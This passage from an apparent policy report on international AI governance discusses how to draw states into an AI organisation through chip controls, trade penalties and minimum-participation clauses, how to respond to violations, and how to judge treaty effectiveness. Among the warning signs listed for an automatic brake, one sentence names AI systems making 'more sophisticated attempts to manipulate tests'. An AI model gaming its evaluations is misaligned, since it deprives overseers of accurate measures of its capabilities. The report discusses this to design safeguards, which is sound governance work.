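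The nuclear reward is also dangerous, because a state that learns to enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb. Access to advanced AI poses a similar problem. The organisation could let members use a model on a supervised server instead of giving them a copy of its weights, and end their access if they misused it. But a state will concede less in return for access that another government can switch off.

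Security assurances might persuade a state that fears falling behind to join, but they protect it only if the states that give them keep their word. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again on a much larger scale in 2022. An American promise not to use advanced AI to disable China's defences would be more credible if Chinese or neutral assessors could see part of what American developers were building, and the same is true of a Chinese promise.

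### Climate clubs

Trade penalties may persuade states when rewards are not enough. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, studied how large the penalties would have to be to make countries cut carbon emissions. Each country bears the full cost of its own cuts, but most of the benefit goes to others, so each would prefer that others make the cuts. In his proposed club, members keep the price of emitting carbon dioxide above an agreed minimum, through a tax or tradable permits. They also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

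Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and used data on their output, emissions and trade. His program started with a group of members and let random sets of regions join or leave if every region in the set gained by it. It repeated this until no further change would benefit all the regions making it. He tried four carbon prices, each with eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices.

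| Carbon price per ton | Result with tariffs |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Every region joins at a tariff of about 2 or 3 per cent |
| $50 | A 5 per cent tariff achieves more than 90 per cent of the possible gains |
| $100 | Some regions stay out even at 10 per cent |

The club with a $100 carbon price struggles to attract members because the higher price makes membership much more expensive, while the penalty for staying out remains the same. An AI club would have the same difficulty. A small penalty might be enough to get states to adopt incident reporting, but far too small to get them to accept a limit on their best systems.

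Nordhaus gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join when the carbon price is $25 and all other rich countries are already in the club. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out, but with a 4 per cent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off. Most of this comes from the $36.7 billion it would gain by charging the tariff on the remaining outsiders. Without that gain, joining would still leave it $7.4 billion better off.

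These figures assume that outsiders do not retaliate, and Nordhaus would change trade law to forbid it. Hagen and Schneider, in *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, allow for retaliatory tariffs. The penalties then help only if the club is already large. Hagen and Schneider explain in *Boon or Bane* that below a certain size, retaliation hurts members so much that the club falls apart. They find that a successful climate club needs both Europe and the United States. Nordhaus calls his results an extended example and warns about the danger to the world trading system.

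He also found that side payments can lead to endless bargaining. If three members share a gain of 300 equally and any two can change the division, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on. An AI fund should therefore pay by a fixed formula, based for example on the cost of running a regulator, so that members do not have to bargain over every payment.

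High participation is a weaker sign of success for an AI club than for a climate club. If 14 of 15 regions cut their emissions, they achieve most of the benefit of full participation. But if 14 regions restrain their AI development and the other trains a system it cannot control, their restraint could achieve very little.

### When joining starts to pay

Suppose a state loses 20 by joining the AI organisation, and each existing member adds 3 to what the state gains, for example through incident reports and access to that member's market.

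| Existing members | Benefit of joining | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 3 | 9 | −11 |
| 6 | 18 | −2 |
| 7 | 21 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 |

Once there are seven members, a state benefits from joining, and each further member makes joining more attractive. Below this *tipping point*, no state wants to join, even though all would be better off if enough did. Large members can reduce the number needed. If the United States were worth as much to the others as five ordinary members, it would contribute 15, and two more members would be enough.

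Founders can get past the tipping point with a *minimum-participation clause*, under which nobody has to comply until a set number of states have ratified the agreement. If that number is eight and exactly eight states ratify, each gains 3 from each of the seven others, or 21 in total, and loses 20 by complying. Ratifying is then safe, because a state loses nothing if too few others follow and has a net gain of at least 1 if eight or more ratify.

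The clause works less well when outsiders share in the benefits. Suppose they receive 2 of the 3 without contributing, because safer AI in one country also protects its neighbours. With m members, each member gets 3m − 20 and each outsider gets 2m, so members do better than outsiders only when there are more than 20 members. With eight members, each member gets 4 and each outsider gets 16. A ninth state would therefore rather stay out, and each of the eight would prefer another state to take its place.

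Trade penalties lower the tipping point again. If every member imposed a restriction that reduced an outsider's payoff by 1, staying out would be worth only m, and joining would be worth more with eleven or more members.

The entry-into-force clause also has to require ratification by states that account for much of the activity being regulated. The Montreal Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications from parties accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so a group of minor users could not bring it into force. But the more a clause depends on particular states, the more power it gives them. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and several still have not. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the protocol could not take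 effect without Russia, which ratified it in 2004 after winning European support for its entry to the World Trade Organization.

For AI, a clause that brought the agreement into force once its members held two-thirds of large-scale computing capacity would achieve little, because the United States could meet that threshold alone. A threshold high enough to require China as well would let either country block the agreement. The founders could avoid this by setting separate conditions for different obligations. Audits and incident reports could begin with eight members of any size, while limits on frontier training would take effect only when both the United States and China had joined.

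### Barring goods made with uncertified AI

Trager and colleagues would give states a strong commercial reason to join: members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states. The organisation could even make such a ban a condition of certification. Normally, each member has to find the political will to penalise an outsider, and each would rather leave that to others. If the ban were already in every member's law, members would have to act together to avoid enforcing it. Trager and colleagues concede that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that the departure of one large market could lead others to leave in turn.

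The plan is easiest to enforce against AI itself. Regulators can forbid companies to sell an uncertified service to businesses, hospitals or government offices, even though customs officers cannot stop a model at the border. Models that anyone can download are harder to control. A large bank would probably obey a ban on them, but a small firm could run one on its own computer without anybody noticing.

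Goods made with AI's help are even harder to restrict. Suppose a carmaker in A buys brakes from a firm whose engineers used a model from uncertified C to improve the design. The brakes contain no trace of the model, and the engineers may not know where it came from. Members of the Montreal Protocol had the same problem with goods made using CFCs, such as electronics cleaned with them. They concluded in 1993 that a ban was "not feasible" (Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*), even though CFCs had far fewer industrial uses than AI has now.

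A uniform tariff would avoid the need to trace which products AI helped to make. Nordhaus prefers a uniform tariff to one based on the carbon in each product partly because it avoids similar tracing. It would also cover a state whose AI does damage without being used in its exports. But it would punish farmers and textile workers for what an AI developer did, and governments would have to change trade law to allow it. A ban on uncertified AI services is narrower and more practical than a uniform tariff or a ban on every product that AI helped to make.

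Trade law probably allows such a ban. Governments may restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protecting their own industry. They may also restrict trade to protect essential security interests. Trager and colleagues add that rules based on an international standard are easier to defend, and the organisation could provide that standard.

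Trade judges decide whether a restriction is necessary by weighing how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would work. A ban on an untested model that can break into hospital networks has a good chance of passing, but a ban on brakes does not, because a buyer can test the brakes instead. The security exception is broader, but a World Trade Organization panel decided in 2019 that judges may review how a government uses it. A ban would also look arbitrary if its supporters had no certificate themselves, which might be true of the United States.

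Even a legal ban could provoke retaliation. In 2025 China answered American trade measures by restricting exports of rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for motors and electronics. A small AI club that barred Chinese services could face a similar response. *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions* (Hagen and Schneider, 2022) gives the general reason for caution. The ban is better suited to a small state that refuses to join, depends on members' markets and has little to withhold from them.

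### Chips and models as leverage

Chips are easier to control than finished AI, because they are physical goods and few companies can make the best ones. Trager and colleagues would let members export chips only to certified states. Members would also need a "no undercut" rule, which existing groups of arms and technology exporters use to stop one member from selling what another has refused to sell. Without it, a hold-out refused by one member could try another.

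Withholding chips could be the strongest inducement for a hold-out with no chip industry. State C's lax rules are no use to a developer if C cannot get the chips for a data centre. The threat works best before delivery, since delivered chips keep working for years.

Chinese companies could once get round such controls by renting computing power from data centres abroad that used Nvidia chips. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule shows that a supplier can control how its chips are used in third countries, as well as their sale. An AI organisation would need the same control, or developers from a hold-out state could train their models in a member's data centre.

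The American chip controls do not yet give China a reason to join an international organisation, because adopting safety rules would not get them lifted. Trager and colleagues also expect a certificate to be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports. A state that accepted inspections and still got no chips would have made a bad bargain, and other states would notice. To give states a reason to join, the exporting governments would have to promise a definite reward, such as a yearly quota of chips for data centres that the organisation monitors.

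For now, China would have good reason to want such a quota. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

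This advantage will shrink as China builds its own supply, and export controls give it a reason to build faster. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, already serves many of its users with Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). If Huawei's largest site doubled its capacity relative to the American one every year, it would catch up in just under four years. The United States could therefore get more for its chips by negotiating in 2027 than in 2030. Supporters of the controls reply that chips sold to China would strengthen a rival immediately, while China could abandon its safety promises later. Supplying the chips in yearly instalments, with inspections before each one, would reduce that risk.

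Access to models is weaker leverage than access to chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that on 12 June 2026 the American government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and that the company disabled them worldwide to comply. A government that had accepted monitoring in exchange for those models would have lost access overnight, through no fault of its own. China offers developing countries cheap or free models that they can download and keep (The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026)). These models are some months behind the best American ones, but a health ministry may still prefer a good model that it can keep.

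Many governments object that conditional access would protect today's leaders, because the same countries would write the standards, make the chips and decide who could buy them. In June, a senior Chinese economic official, Zhao Haibing, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches" to technology. China has an interest in making this complaint, but the history of the nuclear treaty suggests that it would persist long after today's critics have gone.

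The objection is much stronger against withholding chips, which keeps latecomers behind, than against a limit on how capable any system may become, which lets them catch up because the leader has to stop at the limit. The organisation could answer part of the objection by auditing the leaders first and by making access to chips automatic for any state that passes an audit, so that suppliers couldn't add political conditions. Suppliers may refuse to give up that discretion. In that case, a useful minimum would be an exemption like the Montreal Protocol's, which spared non-members from trade restrictions if they complied with its rules.

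### Starting with China or without it

At the G7 summit in June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a coalition led by the United States. According to a source cited by The Next Web, Amodei's plan included shared access to frontier models and a chip trade that excluded China. The meeting produced no commitments.

Besides being quicker, starting without China would make it easier to share secrets, because allies trust one another more, as Trager and colleagues point out. The club could run audits and tests while states in a wider negotiation were still settling the agenda. China might join later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect without China or France, and both joined in 1992.

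That precedent also shows the plan's main weakness, because 22 years is far too long to wait in AI. Until China joined, the club would have to either restrain American developers with no assurance that their closest rivals were holding back too, or exempt those developers from the rules that matter most. China would have time to build up its own organisation in Shanghai, and states that want access and money could use the competition between the two organisations to get easier terms.

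Starting with China would let each side check the other, but it would probably be slower, and each government could weaken the text by threatening to leave. An American president who opposes global regulation would also have to defend inspections by a rival. If a long negotiation failed, the world could be left with no rules and less leverage over chips than it has today.

Allies can build tests, train regulators and share incident reports without China, and this work would be useful even if China never joined. Verifying a joint limit on frontier systems requires China's participation. A club of allies could therefore start the shared work at once and invite Chinese experts to help write the standards from the beginning. It should not make the exclusion of China one of its benefits, as the proposed chip trade would, because China could then join only by ending the arrangement that had attracted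 the other members.

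## Responding to violations

When the organisation finds a state in breach, the other members have to decide whether to help or punish it. A regulator that misses inspections because it has too few staff needs trained inspectors, and a fine would leave it less money to hire them. Such help would not fix a deliberate breach, such as a government hiding a training run. Scholars disagree about how often states break agreements deliberately.

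### Why states break agreements

In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that deliberate violations are rare. They trace most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, to governments that lack the money or skills to do what they promised, and to the time that social and economic changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help.

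Chayes and Chayes assume that states usually comply. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, officials follow established rules because reconsidering each one takes time and effort, and most states accept that treaties bind them. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can prove this assumption or its opposite by counting cases. They and others in what became known as the *managerial school* recommend technical help, clearer rules and discussion, because sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

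Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that most states keep most treaties, but argue that this is because states usually choose to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They therefore look at an agreement's *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. States gain more by cheating on deeper agreements.

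A model of two states that agree to cut tariffs illustrates this. For a 5 per cent cut to last, each state must expect two periods of retaliation if it cheats. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The violator must lose at least as much from the penalty as it gained by cheating, even if that seems out of proportion to the harm it did.

Some evidence supports this view. Downs's *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* reports a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in environmental agreements, although governments that care about a problem may choose both strict rules and strong penalties. The managerial explanations also fail in some cases. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on European air pollution was clearly worded and gave its parties enough time, yet some missed their limits, and the more capable governments did no better than the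 others.

The two schools' remedies can work together. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, but the new rule was also much easier to check.

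For AI, the managerial approach suits a regulator that has carried out only eight of its twelve inspections, or a dispute over whether the compute used to generate training data counts towards a threshold. The enforcement approach suits a hidden training run above an agreed limit, which neither confusion nor a lack of skill could explain. Vague commitments are especially hard to punish. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the White House accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight, so a company could narrow its promise instead of breaking it.

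Patience with a deliberate violator can encourage further violations. Chayes and Chayes describe how the Soviet Union built radars up to 400 kilometres from its border, although a treaty with the United States required them to be on the edge of its territory. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this contributed to the Soviet decision to build another radar about 700 kilometres from the border. An AI organisation could offer violators help to comply by a firm deadline. A government that lacks staff has every reason to accept, whereas one that is hiding something will probably stall.

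### A ladder of responses

The organisation could use seven responses of increasing severity. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Response | Who acts | How fast | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The organisation's staff and the national regulator | Within a day | The state explains or corrects the problem |
| Corrective plan | The state drafts it and the staff approve it | 30 days to agree, six months to finish | Auditors confirm the correction |
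| Public notice | The staff | When a provisional finding stands or the state misses a deadline | The staff publish the correction just as prominently |
| Grey list | The board | At its next quarterly meeting | A visit confirms that the state has carried out its plan |
| Loss of votes and benefits | All members except the violator | Within 30 days of the full finding | Automatically, when inspectors confirm compliance |
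| Chip and market restrictions | Member governments, under their own laws | A day for chips, two months for AI services | Trade resumes in stages, with an inspection before each |
| Referral to the UN Security Council | The board | Days to refer, but the council has no deadline | The council lifts its own measures |

The response to most deficiencies would start with consultation. A serious breach or a refusal of access could lead straight to chip restrictions once the board's time to overturn the provisional finding ran out, six days after the alarm. Restrictions on new chips would not stop a training run on chips the state already has, so the staff should also tell the state to halt the run and let inspectors confirm that it has stopped.

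A state that loses its voting rights should remain bound by its obligations, because expelling it would also end the inspectors' right to enter. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but still expects it to meet the standards. The organisation should also keep sending urgent safety warnings to a violator, as it would to a non-member.

### What a grey list costs a country

The political scientist Julia Morse explains the effect of FATF's grey list as market enforcement in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). Banks and investors treat a listing as a sign of risk and may restrict the country's access to capital, although the list does not forbid anyone to do business there. According to UCLA's summary of her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the country's own banks then press their government for new laws.

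Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated the effect of gray-listing on capital inflows. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the list. Because many other things affect investment, they used a program to select the relevant ones from 2,842 variables, such as American interest rates and each country's credit rating. Capital inflows were lower by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP in the period from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it. The estimate fell to 4.8 per cent when they narrowed the period to one quarter on each side.

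In *Do warnings change behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) used a sample with more listed countries and found a much smaller effect, with inflows falling by an estimated 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when FATF published its decision. Banks often update their automated risk ratings only after official publication, which could explain the timing.

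Collin, Cook and Soramäki used records of payments between banks in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*. Kida and Paetzold also review earlier work by Kudrle, by Farias and de Almeida, and by Balakina and colleagues, who found little or no effect on inflows.

| Work | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows fall by 15–16 per cent |
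| Kida and Paetzold | 81 countries, 28 of them listed, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows fall by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, 45 of them listed, mostly 2005–2022 | Inflows fall by 1.3–2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP |
| Collin and colleagues | Monthly payments, 2004–2014 | Countries receive 7–10 per cent fewer payments, with little sign of an effect on trade |
| Farias and de Almeida | 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries, 7 of them listed, 2000–2006 | Foreign direct investment falls by 0.3–0.4 per cent of GDP |
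| Balakina and colleagues | 126 countries, 29 of them listed, 2000–2015 | No consistent effect on bank inflows |
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect |

In *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) re-ran models that other researchers had used as evidence of market enforcement, and questioned whether the results supported it. Tests of four measures of financial flows have since found no correlation between listing and financial harm. The true effect is therefore uncertain. Kida and Paetzold's figure is probably too high, because listings made up only about 0.7 per cent of their observations and the estimate from the larger group of listed countries is much lower.

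For a country with a yearly GDP of $40 billion, the loss in a quarter would be $760 million on Kida and Paetzold's main estimate, but $130 million to $260 million on Lagarda and Verastegui's. These figures overstate the harm, because a country has to repay the loans it receives. The threat may still influence governments that expect a larger loss than they would suffer.

The damage also continues after a country has reformed. Lagarda and Verastegui find that after FATF removes a country from the list, inflows recover only 40 to 70 per cent of what they lost. This gives countries more reason to avoid being listed, but gives a listed country less reason to reform. It also makes the harm from a mistaken listing hard to undo.

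An AI grey list would need someone to do what banks do for the financial one. Banks avoid listed countries partly because their own regulators can punish them for handling dirty money. Cloud providers, insurers and government buyers have no similar reason to avoid developers from a country with a weak AI regulator. Members could give them one by requiring extra checks on AI services from listed countries. Even then, the penalty would fall mostly on small states. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the effect of financial grey-listing is concentrated in emerging and developing countries. The United States and China also have large domestic markets and domestic investors.

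### Downgrading an aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration uses a more precise penalty. Since 1992 it has assessed whether other countries' aviation regulators meet ICAO standards, and it gives a Category 2 rating to countries whose regulators do not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. American airlines must also stop using their own flight numbers to sell seats on those airlines' flights.

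| Country | Downgrade | Restoration | Time in Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | July 2010 | December 2010 | 4 months |
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 | 14 months |
| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 | 28 months |
| Philippines | January 2008 | April 2014 | 6 years |
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 | 9 years |

India's government approved 75 more full-time inspectors shortly before its downgrade and recovered its rating in just over a year. Thailand had much less to lose, because Thai Airways had ended its flights to the United States weeks before the downgrade. ICAO had also declared a significant safety concern about Thailand in June 2015. Japan and South Korea, where many Thai airlines flew, restricted new flights. Thailand resolved ICAO's concern by October 2017, more than seven years before it satisfied US regulators.

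These cases suggest that a regulator improves faster when the companies it oversees need access to the market that has restricted them. They don't prove it, because the faults differed, the pandemic delayed some of the work, and nobody knows how fast these regulators would have improved without a downgrade.

Under an AI version of the aviation penalty, developers from a state that failed to meet the standards could keep selling their existing models in members' markets but could not release new ones there. Customers would keep the services they rely on, so governments might be more willing to use the penalty. It would hurt a developer more each month as its models fell behind. Each member could apply it alone, as the United States does in aviation, but a small member's market would matter little to a leading developer.

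### Determined and protected violators

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty after breaking it. In 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two suspicious sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty, but suspended the notice a day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium.

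North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice. The Security Council did not impose sanctions over its nuclear programme until October 2006, after its first nuclear test. North Korea tested five more bombs by 2017, despite increasingly severe sanctions. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

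An AI agreement could provide that a state that withdraws remains responsible for earlier breaches, and that chips supplied under the agreement remain subject to inspection. Members could also treat notice of withdrawal during an investigation as grounds for stopping chip shipments immediately. These measures would not get inspectors back into a country that had expelled them.

Syria stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention and relied on a protector to block sanctions. It had joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat to bomb the country, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but chemical attacks continued. In August 2016, investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed Syrian government forces for two chlorine attacks, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions the following February. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, by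 87 votes to 15.

A government fighting for survival had little reason to care about those votes. Destroying the declared chemicals was a substantial achievement, but it followed a threat of force that the OPCW could not have made itself. The investigations may also have helped later, because when the Assad government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities invited inspectors in, the OPCW already had a list of unanswered questions.

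The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way round the veto, known as *snapback*. Any party to the deal could tell the Security Council that Iran had seriously broken it. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Each permanent member could veto that vote, so a single one could bring the sanctions back even if Iran's allies objected. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

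The procedure worked, but Russia and China rejected the result as invalid. The procedure also came late, because Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019. By 2025 Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs if enriched further. The United States had left the deal and restored its own sanctions in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran therefore faced much of the penalty for violating the deal before it had done so, which gave it less reason to comply.

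An AI organisation could respond to a determined violator by publishing the evidence, cutting off new chips and warning potential victims, but it could not force the state to stop. If the violator had a powerful ally, the organisation could use only measures that members carry out themselves. The United States and China can both veto Security Council sanctions, so referring either of them to the Council would achieve little beyond a public debate. Each government is likely to be swayed only by penalties that the other can impose.

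### When cheating pays before the penalty arrives

In the compliance condition, s is what a violator loses in each period after inspectors catch it. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a 0.2 chance of detection, the penalty began in the next period. North Korea did not face nuclear sanctions until almost four years after it announced its withdrawal. The table shows how a delay of four periods changes the penalty needed to deter a single violation.

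| Situation | Penalty needed at δ = 0.9 | Penalty needed at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain, no delay | 5.6 | 50 |
| One-off gain, penalty delayed by four periods | 8.5 | 800 |
| Gain of 10 in every period, no delay | 56 | 100 |

The last row shows a violation that members cannot reverse. Suppose a state trains a forbidden model and then earns 10 from it in every period, even after inspectors detect the violation. With a single chance of detection, the penalty needed is ten times as large for the patient state and twice as large for the impatient one. Patience usually makes a state easier to deter, but here it also makes future profits from the violation matter more.

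Members can respond by reducing what the violator gains as well as by raising the penalty. They could ban every service built on the forbidden model until inspectors have watched the owner delete it, although a hidden copy might survive. If the owner has published the model's weights, no penalty can recall them. The organisation should then concentrate on helping hospitals, banks and other likely targets defend themselves, and punish the violator mainly to deter others.

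### Automatic brakes and automatic penalties

The best time to act is before a dangerous model exists. Wagman, who has chaired a FATF group on risk, proposes that governments agree on warning signs in advance. These could include a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI systems do by themselves, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual increase in compute. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was developing faster than safeguards, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work.

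Such a brake has a big advantage over a penalty, because nobody has to prove that a state has done wrong. It can also make inspection easier. Power meters can help show whether a site has stopped training, whereas inspectors have to use their judgement to decide whether safeguards are keeping up. The founders would still have to set a numerical threshold for each warning sign. For example, the largest training runs could pause once AI systems complete a set share of a standard list of research tasks. Developers would supply much of the data, so resident assessors would need to check it. A state determined to cheat could ignore the brake, so the members would still need penalties.

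Penalties could also take effect automatically, without a vote. Downs and colleagues explain that governments tend to avoid this in trade, where leaders keep penalties low because they expect to need to break the rules themselves one day. Automatic penalties are therefore more credible, and they give the violator's allies less time to obstruct them. World Trade Organization members made a similar change when they agreed that retaliation would go ahead unless all of them objected.

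One automatic penalty is *matched suspension*, in which the other parties stop observing the rule that the violator broke. The law of treaties allows suspension after a serious breach. When Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, the United States in turn stopped sharing data but said it would stay within the treaty's weapons limits. This avoided an immediate arms race but did not bring Russia back before the treaty expired in February 2026.

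For AI, matched suspension makes sense for a limit on capability, because it denies the violator a lasting lead, but not much sense for testing or security. If China skipped safety tests, the United States would only add a second untested system by skipping its own.

Automatic suspension can also let a measurement error end an agreement. If inspectors check two compliant states every month, and each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 21 per cent in the first year and 70 per cent over five years. If each state answers the other's suspension with its own, one mistake could set off what critics of sanctions, quoted by Downs and colleagues, call "a long echo of alternating retaliations". Requiring a second, independent check of the same accuracy to confirm each alarm before suspension would reduce the five-year risk to about 1 per cent.

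The first automatic step should therefore be cheap and easy to reverse. After an alarm, the rules could require the operator to preserve its records and pause the suspicious job for up to 72 hours while inspectors look for a different kind of evidence. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, pausing 100,000 chips for 72 hours would cost about $14 million, which the organisation could repay if the alarm proved false. Chip shipments could stop automatically once the provisional finding stood, and resume automatically if the panel's full finding cleared the state. The members should suspend a capability limit only after the full finding, and set a date for restoring it, so that a state that returns to compliance does not have to renegotiate the agreement.

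## Judging whether the regime works

Members need to assess four results separately: whether states join, whether they comply, whether developers behave differently because of the rules, and whether harm falls. Members could punish every violation they find and still not know whether the agreement has made AI safer. Scholars of environmental agreements disagree about which results count as effectiveness, according to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*. Some look at what an agreement produces, and others at whether it has solved the problem.

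### From membership to less harm

The World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco treaty shows that wide membership does not guarantee that a treaty reduces harm. By 2019, 181 countries had ratified it. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) compared cigarette consumption in 71 countries before and after 2003. World consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, and it did not fall significantly faster after the treaty. In high-income and European countries, adults smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than expected from earlier trends, but in Asia and in low- and middle-income countries they smoked over 500 more. The policies the treaty recommends, such as higher taxes, reduce smoking where governments carry them out fully, but many governments had joined without doing so.

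Harm from advanced AI will be harder to measure than smoking, because the worst accidents are rare. Suppose the organisation cuts the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of avoiding one for three years rises only from 94 to 97 per cent, so three years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the risk had fallen. By the same arithmetic as the 300 failed break-in attempts, members would need about 300 years without one to show that the yearly risk was below 1 per cent. For the first few years, they will have to judge the organisation mainly by whether it has changed what developers do.

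### Why high compliance may prove little

Suppose ten states sign an agreement on testing and nine comply. If eight of the nine already required the tests, the agreement has changed the conduct of one state, even though the compliance rate is 90 per cent. States tend to join agreements they already meant to keep, which is the *selection problem* that Downs and colleagues raised. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares it to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. Any later difference in health may come from the drug or from the kind of person who chose to take it.

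Political scientists have argued for two decades about whether international commitments change what governments do, using the example of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. The IMF neither rewards them for accepting nor punishes them for refusing, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the promise. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent.

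In 2000, Beth Simmons estimated how much of this gap was due to the commitment. After allowing for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth, she found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. She argued that a government that signs stakes its reputation with investors.

Von Stein replied that most of the change came before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, starting about four years before signing. The IMF usually urged countries to lift their restrictions before they signed. Governments may also have taken both steps for reasons that nobody can measure directly, such as a new belief in open markets. When von Stein allowed for such reasons, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect after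 that. She concluded that the commitment mainly screened out countries that would not have complied.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may also lift its restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the earlier change. Von Stein had anticipated this argument and pointed out that restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing, which is odd if governments were protecting their reputations.

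Simmons and Hopkins also showed that von Stein had changed several parts of the calculation at once. With her other choices unchanged, the first-year effect was 13.7 points when they assumed no hidden reasons for signing and 9.8 points when they allowed for such reasons. Hidden reasons explained only about 4 points of the difference. They then compared signatories with non-signatories that had similar records and economies.

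| Work | How it deals with selection | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Allows for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein | Also models hidden reasons for signing | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Match signatories with similar non-signatories | 24 points in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Model hidden reasons with looser assumptions | 6 points on average for signatories |

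The matched estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 4 to 43 points, and matching cannot remove unmeasured differences. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, concluded that both sides were partly right. They found a smaller effect than Simmons had, but it lasted about ten years. They also estimated that signing would have changed the behaviour of the countries that stayed out by 10.5 points, nearly twice as much as it changed signatories' behaviour.

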